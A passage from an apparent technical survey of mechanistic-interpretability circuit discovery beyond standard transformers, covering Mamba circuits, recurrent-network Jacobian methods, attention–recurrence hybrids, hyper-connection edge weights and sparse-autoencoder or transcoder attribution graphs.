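Ensign and Garriga-Alonso next asked which layers need to move information between tokens. They fed corrupted values into every layer's convolution, which also corrupts what the states receive, then restored layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most. Layer 39 was always restored first. When accuracy reached about 90%, every set of restored layers contained layers 39 and 15, while 82% left out layer 0. Layer 0 therefore seems to work mostly on each token by itself. The test only blocks movement of information that differs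 between the two prompts, so it can't rule out other movement that the task also needs.

Inside layer 39, the convolution shifts each name forward by one token before the layer writes it into its state. When the researchers patched single slices, the important slice was the one that reads the previous token, at the position just after a name. They also averaged the layer's state-space inputs for each name. Subtracting one name's average and adding another's changed the answer as intended more than 95% of the time, which suggests that the layer represents names roughly linearly.

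Averages taken at the first three name positions were interchangeable with one another, but much less so with averages from the last two, where names occur for the second time. The convolution in this model effectively reaches back only two tokens, so it can't detect that repetition, and some earlier layer must already have marked it.

Layer 39 appears to send its result only to the final token. The positional circuit also contained weak connections from this layer at other positions, but removing them all lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

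### How far the Mamba result goes

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso call this initial evidence that "circuit-based mechanistic interpretability tools work well for the Mamba architecture". The evidence for layer 39 is good, because several kinds of intervention give consistent results. ACDC also recovered the one-token shift without being set up to look for it. The evidence that automated search works well is weaker. The paper covers one model and one task, and leaves the docstring and greater-than tasks to future work. It has no hand-made circuit for comparison and doesn't report how random circuits of the same size perform.

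The coarse nodes also made the test easier, since GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges in the usual graph, over 26 times as many. In the EAP runs, each edge connects two layers at the same token, and information moves between tokens only inside the nodes. These runs therefore test the methods mainly on the residual stream, which both Mamba and GPT-2 have. The ACDC run includes edges inside the layers, but it has no separate edges for $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$, so it can't detect the kind of cancellation in the example above.

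Smaller nodes would be expensive. If each of the 2,048 channels in every layer were a node, the edges between channels of different layers alone would number

$$1{,}128 \times 2{,}048^2 \approx 4.7\ \text{billion}.$$

Channels are also less independent than attention heads, because Mamba computes $\Delta$, $B$ and $C$ from all the channels of a layer. The graph would need either separate nodes for the gates or a copy of the gate computation in every channel node. Mamba-2's heads are a more practical size for nodes, with 80 per layer in the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

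### Induction within a single layer

In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) used path patching to study how Mamba continues a repeated sequence. They gave a 24-layer, 130-million-parameter Mamba model random sequences of the form A B … A, after which it should predict B. In the corrupted sequences, a different token replaced B.

The paper's first experiment patched each layer's state just before the second A, while blocking effects through other layers' states. Patching layer 17 lowered the logit of B by 8.1 to 10.2, depending on the distance between the two As. Layer 20 came next, with drops of 0.7 to 2.0. The paper describes the remaining layers as mostly irrelevant, although patching layer 12 lowered the logit by about 2 at the two longest distances.

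The state of layer 17 depends on its inputs at all earlier tokens, so the researchers patched those inputs one position at a time. Only patching at the token after B had a large effect, lowering the logit by 9.1 to 16.8. They then patched the values that enter the convolution. Changing the value at B lowered the logit by 9.1 to 15.2. In another set of corrupted sequences, they replaced the first A instead, and changing the value at that position lowered the logit by 8.3 to 11.4. The convolution therefore combines A and B at the token after B, and the layer stores the pair in its state, which it can use to retrieve B when A occurs again.

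A transformer typically needs two heads in different layers for induction, a previous-token head and an induction head. In Mamba, the convolution plays the role of the previous-token head and the state plays that of the induction head, both in layer 17. A graph with whole layers as nodes would show that layer 17 is important but hide most of the algorithm inside it. The node boundaries that fit GPT-2 happen to separate the two steps of induction, but the natural boundaries in Mamba put both steps in one node.

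*Towards Universality* concludes that the two architectures implement the same induction algorithm, but acknowledges comparing the circuits only qualitatively. Its experiments also patch each token's entire input to the state, which changes the gates at that token along with the content, so we can't tell from the large drops how much of the effect comes from each.

The study found the same one-token delay in an early look at IOI, consistent with Ensign and Garriga-Alonso's finding in a larger model. Neither team knows why Mamba does this. The delay affects how one should draw a positional graph, because if a label such as "first name" covers only the name's own tokens, the write into the state falls in another span that looks unrelated.

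### Blocking the flow from one token

In a transformer, setting a single attention score to minus infinity stops head 5 at token 9 from attending to token 3. The unrolled sum in Mamba-2.8b has a separate term for each earlier token, so Sharma and colleagues tried to block a token in a similar way by subtracting its term from a later token's output. In copying and fact-recall tasks, the model could often still use information from that token.

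This is because the convolution in Mamba-2.8b covers four tokens, so the three tokens after token 3 also carry some of its information into the state. That information can't simply be subtracted too, because the SiLU after the convolution mixes it with everything else. For example, if the convolution adds two values of 1, the SiLU of their sum is about 1.76. Removing one value lowers the result by about 1.03, but that value alone would produce only about 0.73, so its share of the 1.76 is not well defined.

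Sharma and colleagues settled for a cruder intervention. In ten neighbouring layers at a time, they replaced a token's input to the convolution with an average over 10,000 tokens of other text. This blocks the token's influence on all later tokens through the convolution and the state, instead of on one chosen token. They tested it on 700 facts, with prompts such as "Michael Jordan professionally played".

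Blocking the relation tokens, which are those outside the subject's name, reduced the probability of the right answer by up to half in early to middle layers. Blocking the subject tokens reduced it in the early layers and again in layers 43 to 48. Sharma and colleagues note that this resembles the flow of factual information in GPT models. They caution that they can't make strong claims about the final token, because the intervention changes all the tokens in between.

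In Mamba's equations, a token's gates depend on its input, so averaging the input of a blocked token also changes how much of the older text the state keeps. When blocking a word like "played" hurts the answer, part of the damage could come from the state losing information about "Michael Jordan". Keeping the clean $\Delta$ at the blocked token would remove that possibility.

### Networks whose state changes non-linearly

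Older recurrent networks apply a non-linear function $\phi$ to the state at every step:

$$h_t = \phi(W h_{t-1} + U x_t).$$

We can still unroll such a network into an acyclic graph, but the tokens no longer contribute separately, even with every gate held fixed. Let the state be one number with $h_t = \max(0,\, h_{t-1} + x_t)$, and let the inputs be 2, −3 and 1. The state goes from 2 to 0 to 1. Setting the first input to zero leaves the final state at 1. If the second input is already zero, however, setting the first to zero lowers the final state from 3 to 1. The first input's effect therefore depends on a later token.

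One can approximate the network near the path it actually took. The Jacobian $J_t = \partial h_t / \partial h_{t-1}$ contains the slope of each new state value with respect to each old one. *Time-Scale Coupling Between States and Parameters in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) writes the effect of a small change at step $k$ on the state at step $t$ as a product of these matrices,

$$\mathcal{M}_{t,k} = J_t\, J_{t-1} \cdots J_{k+1}.$$

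Within a Mamba layer, $J_t$ equals $\bar A_t$ because the gates depend on the layer's input and not on its state. The product is therefore exact for changes to the state of any size. In the non-linear example, the product is zero because the slope at the second step is zero. This is correct for small changes to the first input, but it does not show that the first input would matter if the second were absent.

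*Time-Resolved Circuit Discovery in RNNs via Windowed Causal Interventions and Local Linearization* (2025) ablates neurons during a limited window of time steps to find those the task depends on, and uses Jacobians to estimate how strongly the neurons influence one another at each step. The graph's nodes are single neurons, and the strength of an edge can change from step to step. The method identifies important neurons by intervening on them, but it estimates edge strengths from derivatives, much as EAP does.

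The researchers checked the method on artificial tasks with known mechanisms, including a ring attractor, a network that stores a quantity such as a direction as a bump of activity on a ring of neurons. They also trained networks to store a value until a signal tells them to switch it, with a context that controls which signals count. When the context changed, the memory circuit stayed the same, while a separate gating circuit reconfigured itself. A single decision could therefore cover all copies of a memory edge, but the gating edges need separate decisions at different steps. The same choice arises in looped transformers.

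A later version of the work, *MechInterp for Recurrent Computation* (2026), reports high precision in recovering known circuits. It applies the method to anatomically constrained networks that model brain activity, trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior data, and finds that VIP cells, a class of inhibitory neuron, take part in processing unexpected stimuli. The approach may be hard to scale to language models because a Jacobian for $n$ neurons has $n^2$ entries at every time step.

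Saturated neurons cause a problem similar to the zero slope above. For this reason, *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), which fits models to a simulated zebrafish brain, averages the Jacobian over eleven states. All neurons have the same activity within each state, and this activity ranges from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 across the states. Averaging helps here as it does in EAP-IG, but it is unusual for all neurons in a brain to be equally active, and the resulting connections describe the network in general rather than at a particular moment.

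Researchers have also described recurrent networks without drawing components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes studies from the 1990s that grouped a network's hidden states and treated each group as one state of a finite-state automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads input. Cycles cause no problem in such a diagram because the arrows stand for transitions, not values sent between components. But the diagram doesn't show which neurons are responsible for a transition.

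### Models that mix attention and recurrence

Hybrid models combine recurrent layers with some attention, either sequentially or in parallel. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) uses an example of each. Qwen3.5-0.8B is sequential, with 18 layers of linear attention (a form of recurrence) and 6 of ordinary attention. A small Falcon model is parallel, and in each of its 36 blocks an attention path and a Mamba-2 path read the same input. In a component graph, the parallel paths of a block have no edge between them, like the attention heads and MLP of a Pythia layer.

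Several studies have examined which part of a model retrieves information from earlier in the text. In *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, Michalak and Abreu (2025) removed attention from RecurrentGemma and Jamba, and retrieval accuracy fell to 0%. When they kept only 15% of the attention heads, retrieval remained nearly perfect. They conclude that retrieval depends exclusively on attention.

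*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) gives similar evidence. It describes a hybrid made from Llama-3.2-1B by keeping 20 attention heads and converting the other 492 into state-space heads. Eleven of the 20 attention heads proved critical for retrieval, compared with five of the 492 state-space heads. The researchers kept those 20 heads for their importance to retrieval in the original model, which partly explains the difference.

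In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) replaced values instead of removing components, and found a larger role for recurrence. Their questions need two lookups. To answer "Where is the ball?", the model has to find that the ball belongs to Alice and then use "Alice" as the key to look up where she is.

To follow the key, they copied the residual stream at the last token from one story into another. In the first story, Alice is in the office, and row 14 of the list of facts contains this fact. In the second, Alice is in the garden, and row 14 contains the fact that Bob is in the kitchen. The new answer indicates what the copied vector contained.

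| Content of the copied vector | Answer it favours |
|---|---|
| The finished answer | Office |
| The key, "Alice" | Garden |
| The row number | Kitchen |

Kale and colleagues use a fourth place, the hall, as a baseline because none of these accounts predicts it. They subtract the change in its logit from the changes in the other three places' logits.

In Nemotron-H, a sequential hybrid, the effect of the key grew until layer 40, the last attention layer. After that layer, it vanished and the effect of the finished answer jumped. Attention accounted for 95% of the rise in the answer's effect, although only four of the model's 28 token-mixing layers use attention. Eight heads, selected on separate examples, carried most of the effect of the copied vector.

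The recurrent layers help bring the key to those heads. The researchers took two runs that differed only in the key, Alice or Bob, and swapped the outputs of selected recurrent layers. Part of the lookup then switched from Alice to Bob. But swapping other recurrent layers, chosen because they seemed to contribute almost nothing to the key, also produced some lookup of Bob, and in Nemotron-H it produced nearly as much as swapping the selected layers did. Only swapping the selected layers substantially reduced the lookup of Alice. The evidence that these layers are necessary for looking up Alice is therefore stronger than the evidence that they are the only route by which the key reaches the heads.

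A component graph can represent this handoff as edges from recurrent layers to the queries of attention heads. It has more difficulty with a finding by Kale and colleagues, who wrote a different fact into the memory of recurrent layers after the last attention layer. In some of the seven hybrids they tested, this raised the odds of the matching answer by a factor of 1.3 to 2.7, while three showed no such reading from memory.

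The result counts against the claim that retrieval depends exclusively on attention. It is consistent with the 0% that Michalak and Abreu measured, because a model may need attention to retrieve anything and still take part of its answer from recurrent memory. An experiment that only removes attention couldn't have distinguished needing attention from depending on it exclusively.

At the last token, a recurrent layer has two inputs: the residual stream from the layers below and the memory of earlier tokens. Kale and colleagues patched them separately. A graph that pools all positions keeps the memory inside the layer's node, so ACDC or EAP could identify the layer but not which input supplied the fact. A graph for hybrids would need a separate edge for the memory, at least at the tokens where the model gives its answer.

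## Dense connections and several residual streams

The usual component graph for circuit discovery already connects every component to all later layers, so dense wiring need not be a problem. ACDC and EAP work on this graph because each edge delivers one term of a plain sum.

Some architectures make such connections explicit. In DenseNet, an image-recognition network from 2017, a layer receives the outputs of the earlier layers in its block side by side instead of added together. If layer A outputs (2, 1) and layer B outputs (0, −1), the next layer reads (2, 1, 0, −1). Patching A's edge overwrites the first two entries and leaves B's unchanged. The input is still a sum, (2, 1, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0, −1), so these edges are exactly separable. They are even easier to handle than GPT-2's because each sender's output occupies its own entries.

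DenseFormer is a transformer in which each block reads a weighted sum of the states after all earlier blocks. Training sets the weights, which are then the same for every prompt. Suppose a block reads the state after block 2 plus 0.25 times the state after block 1. A head in block 1 contributed to both states, so its edge has a weight of 1.25, while the edge from a head in block 2 has a weight of 1. The patch formula only needs to multiply each output by its known edge weight.

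When the weights depend on the input, the model no longer meets the condition of fixed wiring. Expert routing also fails this condition, because it sends each token to a few of a layer's many MLPs. Designs with several residual streams fail it more subtly, since every connection exists on every prompt but its strength varies.

### The weight of an edge in hyper-connections

Zhu and colleagues proposed hyper-connections in 2024. The model keeps $n$ residual streams, often four, as the rows of a matrix $X_l$. In this section, a layer means either an attention layer or an MLP, which each have their own connections. Layer $l$ updates the streams by

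$$X_{l+1} = H_{\text{res}}^{\,l}\, X_l + (H_{\text{post}}^{\,l})^{\top} F_l\big(H_{\text{pre}}^{\,l}\, X_l\big).$$

The read weights $H_{\text{pre}}$ combine the $n$ streams into one vector, the layer's input. The layer computes its output $o_l = F_l(H_{\text{pre}}^{\,l} X_l)$, and the write weights $H_{\text{post}}$ determine how much of $o_l$ goes to each stream. The $n \times n$ mixing matrix $H_{\text{res}}$ blends the existing streams with one another.

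We can follow one layer's output through this update. Layer $i$ adds $(H_{\text{post}}^{\,i})^{\top} o_i$ to the streams. Every layer between $i$ and $j$ multiplies this contribution by its mixing matrix, and layer $j$ then applies its read weights. What arrives at layer $j$ is $w_{ij}\,o_i$, where

$$w_{ij} = H_{\text{pre}}^{\,j}\; H_{\text{res}}^{\,j-1} \cdots H_{\text{res}}^{\,i+1}\; (H_{\text{post}}^{\,i})^{\top}.$$

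A row vector times square matrices times a column vector is a single number. The input of layer $j$ is therefore a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier outputs, so every edge of the usual graph still exists. The heads of an attention layer share its write weights, so they all have the same weight $w_{ij}$ to a given receiver.

Take two streams and one layer between sender and receiver. The sender writes only to the first stream, so $H_{\text{post}} = (1, 0)$. The mixing matrix has rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75), which leaves 0.75 of the output in the first stream and 0.25 in the second. If the receiver's read weights are (0.2, 0.8), then

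$$w = 0.2 \times 0.75 + 0.8 \times 0.25 = 0.35.$$

But the model computes the read weights from the streams, so the weights might be (0.8, 0.2) on another prompt. The same edge would then have a weight of 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

### Freezing the weights, patching them or giving them nodes

Suppose that, from the clean prompt to the corrupted one, one entry of the sender's output falls from 10 to 6 and the edge's weight rises from 0.35 to 0.65. Patching this edge could then mean several things.

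| Patch | Receiver gets | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 | |
| Output only, weight frozen | 0.35 × 6 = 2.1 | −1.4 |
| Weight only | 0.65 × 10 = 6.5 | +3.0 |
| Output and weight together | 0.65 × 6 = 3.9 | +0.4 |

With the weights frozen at their clean values, the experiment measures what the receiver does with a different output from the sender along the clean run's routes. The edges are then separable, and EAP needs only one extra factor in its score:

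$$s_{ij} = w_{ij}\,(o'_i - o_i)\cdot\frac{\partial L}{\partial\,\mathrm{in}_j}.$$

As with a frozen layer-norm divisor, the price is that the graph fails the third check, the one with every edge patched.

Patching the product $w_{ij}\,o_i$ as one value passes that check, because the products add up to the real input in both runs. However, the weight depends on everything in the streams, including what other layers wrote. If the sender's output were 10 on both prompts, patching the product would still change the receiver's input from 3.5 to 6.5, so the circuit would include the edge even though the sender's output had not changed.

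The remaining option is to treat the weights as nodes. Each layer gets a routing node that reads all the streams and outputs the layer's read, write and mixing weights, and the experimenter can patch these weights separately from the layers' outputs. The same approach works for the input-dependent gates of a state-space model, but each of those gates belongs to one layer, while a mixing matrix affects edges between many pairs of layers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has 86 attention and MLP layers, so a graph with one node per layer has 3,828 edges, including those from the embedding and to the output. Of these, 1,892 run through the mixing matrix of the 43rd layer. A patch to that matrix can therefore change the weights of nearly half the graph's edges at once, and it has no counterpart in GPT-2.

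EAP users have to choose whether to include the effect of changing the routing weights, even if they don't notice the choice. An ordinary backward pass includes it, because gradients also flow through the routing computation, so the gradient at a stream combines this effect with the effect of the stream's content. To leave it out, the software has to treat the weights as constants.

### The manifold constraint

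The product of mixing matrices in $w_{ij}$ can also make training unstable. If each of 86 matrices enlarged a signal by 5%, the signal would grow about 66-fold. *DeepSeek-V4* reports frequent numerical instability when many layers with plain hyper-connections are stacked. Manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC), which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevent this by requiring every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning that it has no negative entries and each row and column adds up to 1. The matrix in the example above meets these conditions.

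To get such a matrix, DeepSeek's models first compute a raw one and take the exponential of each entry to make it positive. They then divide each column by its sum and then each row by its sum, repeating this for 20 rounds. Sigmoids keep the read weights between 0 and 1 and the write weights between 0 and 2.

Because the constraint makes each column add up to 1, mixing can move a layer's output between streams without changing the total. Each row also adds up to 1, so identical streams stay identical. The model starts with a copy of the embedding in every stream, so the embedding's weight at a receiver is the sum of the receiver's read weights. In the example, this sum is 1 on both prompts, although the weight of the other edge changes from 0.35 to 0.65.

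Repeated mixing also evens out the streams. With five such layers between sender and receiver instead of one, the weights on the two prompts would be 0.49 and 0.51, and it would hardly matter which stream the receiver reads. With no mixing, they would be 0.2 and 0.8. How strongly the trained model mixes its streams therefore partly determines how much the weights depend on the prompt.

Under the constraint, the wiring can still vary with the input. In *DeepSeek-V4*, each raw weight is a learned constant plus a term computed from the current streams. The factors that scale this term start small but can grow during training.

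### Attention over earlier layers

Attention Residuals, a design from the developers of the Kimi models, keep every earlier output and let each layer choose among them. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input of layer $l$ as

$$a_l = \sum_{i<l} \alpha_{l,i}\, o_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_i)\big)}{\sum_{k<l}\exp\!\big(q_l^{\top}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(o_k)\big)},$$

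where $o_0$ is the embedding and RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size. The query $q_l$ is a learned constant of the layer. The weights vary from prompt to prompt only because the outputs do.

A softmax makes each edge's weight depend on the others, as in attention between token positions. Suppose a layer reads only A, with a weight of 0.75, and B, with a weight of 0.25, and one entry of their outputs is 4 for A and 2 for B. The layer reads 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 in that entry. If we set A's output to zero and freeze the weights, the layer reads 0.5. If the model recomputes the weights instead, the zero vector gets a score of 0 and still receives some weight. If B's score is also 0, which is consistent with the clean weights, each gets a weight of 0.5 and the layer reads 1. If we remove A from the softmax, B gets a weight of 1 and the layer reads 2. A report that says only that A's edge was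 removed could mean any of these three procedures.

Storing every output takes a lot of memory, so one version instead adds up the outputs of several neighbouring layers and attends to the sums. *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026) describes how layers inside an unfinished group also read its partial sum. Each later layer gives all the components in a finished group the same weight, which the model computes from their sum, so patching one component can change the weight for all of them.

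### Language models that use these designs

DeepSeek has released the weights of both V4 models, which use mHC with four streams. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a language model that uses a modified mHC, which also has four streams and has weights that depend on the token.

Qwen's developers kept the four streams but dropped the mixing matrix. They report in *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) that mixing brought no significant improvement once the read and write weights were flexible enough. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next instead normalises each stream separately and reads it through a gate with one value for every entry of the vector. Tencent's Hy4-preview also has four streams and carries each one forward unmixed, according to Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*

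*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses the grouped version of Attention Residuals. Each group contains eight layers, four of attention and four of experts.

With all input-dependent weights frozen, each design gives an edge a definite weight at each token, but the weight takes a different form.

| Model | Weight of an edge at one token |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4, Motif 3 | One number for each sending and receiving layer |
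| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | One number for each entry of the vector |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base | One number for each group of eight layers and receiving layer, once the group is complete |

In Qwen's design, stream $c$ is a plain sum of what the layers wrote to it. If layer $i$ writes with strength $s_{i,c}$ and layer $j$ reads through gate $G_{j,c}$, the edge's weight is the vector

$$w_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c=1}^{n} s_{i,c}\;\frac{G_{j,c}\odot\gamma_{j,c}}{\rho_{j,c}},$$

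where $\rho_{j,c}$ is the divisor that normalises the stream, $\gamma_{j,c}$ is a learned scale and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. Normalisation comes before the streams are combined, so each stream has its own divisor to freeze.

Because there is no mixing, the Qwen team could split what each block reads into exact contributions from every earlier block. They found that one stream preserves early attention outputs across many layers, while the other three carry mostly local information. These contributions are close to a list of edge weights for a component graph, but they only show what a block receives. An experimenter would still have to patch them to find out whether the block uses them.

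### How much the weights vary in trained models

If the weights hardly changed between prompts, we could treat them as constants and search the graph as in DenseFormer. Zhao and colleagues tested part of this on DeepSeek-V4-Flash by changing its connections without retraining. They measured accuracy on six benchmarks and perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts text better.

In the second half of the model, the mixing matrices are close to the identity matrix, which leaves every stream as it is. Replacing them with exact identity matrices raised perplexity by 1.9% and left average accuracy unchanged. The same replacement in the first half raised perplexity by 41%. But when Zhao and colleagues replaced each early matrix with its own average over ordinary web text, perplexity rose by only 0.2% and average accuracy fell by 0.25 percentage points. The early layers therefore depend on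 their particular matrices, but they seem to depend little on how those matrices vary from token to token.

An experimenter could therefore fix the mixing in this model and study the slightly altered model that results. The averages may still hide effects on single tasks. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 1.4 points with the averaged matrices. Zhao and colleagues didn't combine the averaged early matrices with the identity matrices in later layers, so it is unknown how much performance would drop if both were fixed.

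They did not replace the read and write weights with averages. The weights look fairly stable at a given layer, since within a text the same stream had the largest read weight on 87% of tokens, averaged over layers, and the same stream had the largest write weight on 91%. However, all four weights can change while the largest stays on one stream, and small weights can matter. When every layer could write to only its two most heavily weighted streams, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.8% to 58.2%, while accuracy on the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU stayed at 85.4%. With three streams, GSM8K accuracy was 94.8%.

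The Qwen team's experiments suggest that varying the read and write weights with the input is useful. The team trained otherwise matching models with one residual stream, with four streams and fixed weights, and with four streams and input-dependent weights. Going from one stream to four with fixed weights raised the average benchmark score by 1.58 points and lowered the training loss by 0.021. Making the weights depend on the input raised the score by another 1.98 points but lowered the loss by only 0.002. Small changes in average loss or perplexity are therefore a poor guide to whether input-dependent weights matter for a task.

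Circuit discovery also depends on whether the weights differ between a clean prompt and its corrupted partner, which the average over ordinary text does not directly show. This is easy to measure by computing every $w_{ij}$ in both runs before searching. One can also patch all the outputs while keeping the clean weights and see how far the result is from the corrupted run. If the gap is small, freezing the weights loses little for that task, but if it is large, a circuit found with frozen weights leaves out much of what distinguishes the two prompts.

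Smaller models can use their streams quite differently. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* (Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov, 2026) studied models trained on web text with a less resource-intensive variant of mHC. A single stream supplied most of what the layers read and received most of what they wrote. Mixing was again close to the identity after the early layers. Training with mixing fixed to the identity in five of every six layers hardly changed perplexity on the training distribution, though for the larger model it raised perplexity on another collection of web text from 51.0 to 55.2. A model dominated by one stream is close to an ordinary transformer with weighted edges.

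DeepSeek-V4-Flash has no such stream. Two of its four streams have the largest read weight at most layers in the first half of the model, and the other two do at most layers in the second half. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) adds mHC to a model during finetuning, and in that model some layers mix all the streams while others mix almost none. Because routing differs between models, an experimenter has to measure it in each one.

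Alimaskina and colleagues also point out that the numbering of the streams is arbitrary. If we swap streams 1 and 3 everywhere, along with the matching rows and columns of the weights, the model computes the same function. Two training runs can therefore give the same role to different streams. The edge weights $w_{ij}$ don't change, because the swap cancels in the product that defines them. But if a circuit is drawn with a separate edge for each stream, the swap changes its labels even though the computation is the same.

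### Removing and restoring whole streams

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained an mHC language model with 781 million parameters and four streams in order to test what the streams do. They first ran the model normally and saved its streams and mixing matrices. They then set two streams to zero at one layer, with the mixing matrices frozen at their saved values, and measured the KL divergence from the normal predictions. Finally, they restored one of the two streams and calculated how much of the divergence disappeared:

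$$\text{recovery} = 1 - \frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\text{ with one stream restored}}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}\text{ with both at zero}}.$$

The table gives the averages over layers for every pair.

| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the lower-numbered stream | Recovery from restoring the higher-numbered stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
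| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Streams 1 and 3 have similar representations by a standard geometric measure, but restoring stream 3 recovers about 16 points more than restoring stream 1. The two are therefore not interchangeable, which is good evidence against inferring a stream's role from its similarity to another.

Peng and colleagues also conclude that streams 0 and 2 are redundant, since restoring either one repairs most of the damage. This inference is weaker because two streams with separate, additive effects might also produce recovery values around 75%. For small changes, the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change. If two streams each add one unit to the same logit, zeroing both shifts the logit by two units. Restoring either leaves a shift of one unit, which causes a quarter of the divergence, so each stream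 recovers 75% even though neither duplicates the other. This comparison is only rough, since the changes in the experiment were not always small.

Zeroing a stream, like any zero replacement, may also push the model into states that no text produces. The model also recalled facts poorly, passing the researchers' knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 prompts, so they measured changes in the whole output distribution instead of accuracy.

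The experiment patches streams, not edges between heads. At any layer, a stream contains contributions from many earlier layers, and zeroing it changes the input of every later layer that reads it. Suppose stream 2 carries the outputs of two heads, and only one of them matters for a task. Removing stream 2 would hurt performance on the task without showing which head was responsible. To test that head's edge to one receiver, we would use the patch formula with both outputs multiplied by $w_{ij}$, without patching the streams. The frozen matrices of Peng and colleagues would supply part of the weight, but we would also need to save and freeze the read and write weights.

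Training can give the streams clearer roles. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, added two or four streams to ModernBERT, a text encoder, and trained it to retrieve documents with two objectives, one matching words and the other matching meanings. In the specialised version, each objective's final output came from its own half of the streams, while in the control both outputs came from an average of all the streams.

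Specialisation raised the average retrieval score of the smaller four-stream encoder from 0.441 to 0.453. The two versions were similar through most of the network and differed only in the last layers. There, cosine similarity stayed at about 0.99 between streams with the same objective but fell to about 0.26 between streams with different objectives. The gain remained when Agarwal and colleagues retrained both versions with the mixing fixed to the identity, so they conclude that it comes from the read and write weights. This agrees with the results from Qwen, although a retrieval encoder with assigned streams may differ from a language model whose streams all have the same training goal.

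Without mixing, an edge's weight is the sender's write weight times the receiver's read weight, summed over the streams. In the last layer of the specialised encoder, the MLP came to read mostly from the word-matching streams and write mostly to the meaning-matching ones. Its read share on the word-matching streams rose by about 0.3 from a roughly even start, and its write share on them fell by about 0.25. If two neighbouring MLPs in a two-stream model had these shares, the direct edge between them would have a relative weight of 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.35, compared with 0.5 for even shares. Specialised streams can weaken some direct edges without removing any, and a search that treats every edge as a copy of the sender's output would overstate the weakened ones.

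## Choosing units other than heads and MLPs

Loops, recurrent states and hyper-connections complicate graphs whose nodes are architectural components. Researchers have built other graphs from units learned from the model, such as directions in its activations or parts of its weight matrices. These units might avoid some of the difficulties if they fit the model better than its heads and MLPs do.

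Using learned features doesn't always change the graph. In *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, O'Neill and Bui (2024) trained a small network on the attention-head outputs of GPT-2 small for ten prompts per task, five ordinary and five with no correct answer. The network gave each head's output an integer code, and they selected the heads with many codes that occurred only on the ordinary prompts. The search took less than 15 seconds and beat ACDC at recovering hand-found circuits in all but one comparison. But the circuits still consist of heads, so the method only works on models that have attention heads.

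### Features as nodes

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long learned list. Its encoder computes a strength for each feature, and its decoder multiplies each direction by its strength and adds up the results. Training penalises both the error of the sum and the total strength, so most features have a strength of zero on any one input.

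SAE features describe the activations at one place in the model. To find out how one feature produces another, we would still have to follow it through the MLPs in between. A transcoder has the same form as an SAE but imitates a layer. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

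If we replace every MLP with its transcoder, a feature can affect a later feature directly through the residual stream and the attention heads. *DifFRACT* (2026) compared transcoders with SAEs in the image generator FLUX.1[schnell]. At the same sparsity, the transcoders were about as accurate as the SAEs or slightly more accurate in all six comparisons.

### Why the edges are linear

An attribution graph shows how features contributed to a model's output on a single prompt. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) builds these graphs for Gemma-3-4b-it. Their nodes are the token embeddings, the output logits and every feature active at a particular layer and position.

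Suppose a feature has strength $a_j$ and decoder direction $d_j$. It adds $a_j d_j$ to the residual stream. A later feature at the same token has encoder direction $e_i$, and because the stream is a sum, the earlier feature contributes

$$a_j\,(e_i \cdot d_j)$$

to its input, leaving normalisation aside. With $a_j = 2$, $d_j = (1, 0)$ and $e_i = (0.5, 3)$, the contribution is 1. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) uses the same argument for image models.

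A route through an attention head adds more factors. The head multiplies the vector by its value and output matrices and by the attention weight $A_{ts}$ that token $t$ gives to token $s$. Normalisation divides by $\rho_s$ before the head and by $\rho_t$ before the later feature. The contribution is then

$$a_j\;\frac{A_{ts}}{\rho_s\,\rho_t}\;e_i^{\top} W_O W_V\, d_j.$$

In the real model, $A_{ts}$ and the divisors also depend on the stream, so doubling $a_j$ doesn't necessarily double the contribution. If we freeze them at their values on this prompt, everything except $a_j$ is constant and the edge is linear in $a_j$. *Circuit Insights* (2025) gives a similar formula for a single head, with the attention score as a separate factor.

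*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) computes these weights with an algorithm by Ameisen and colleagues. One backward pass for each receiving node gives the weights of all its incoming edges, and the gradients stop at other features so that the weights include only direct effects. The paper analyses at most the 7,500 most influential features per prompt. This takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

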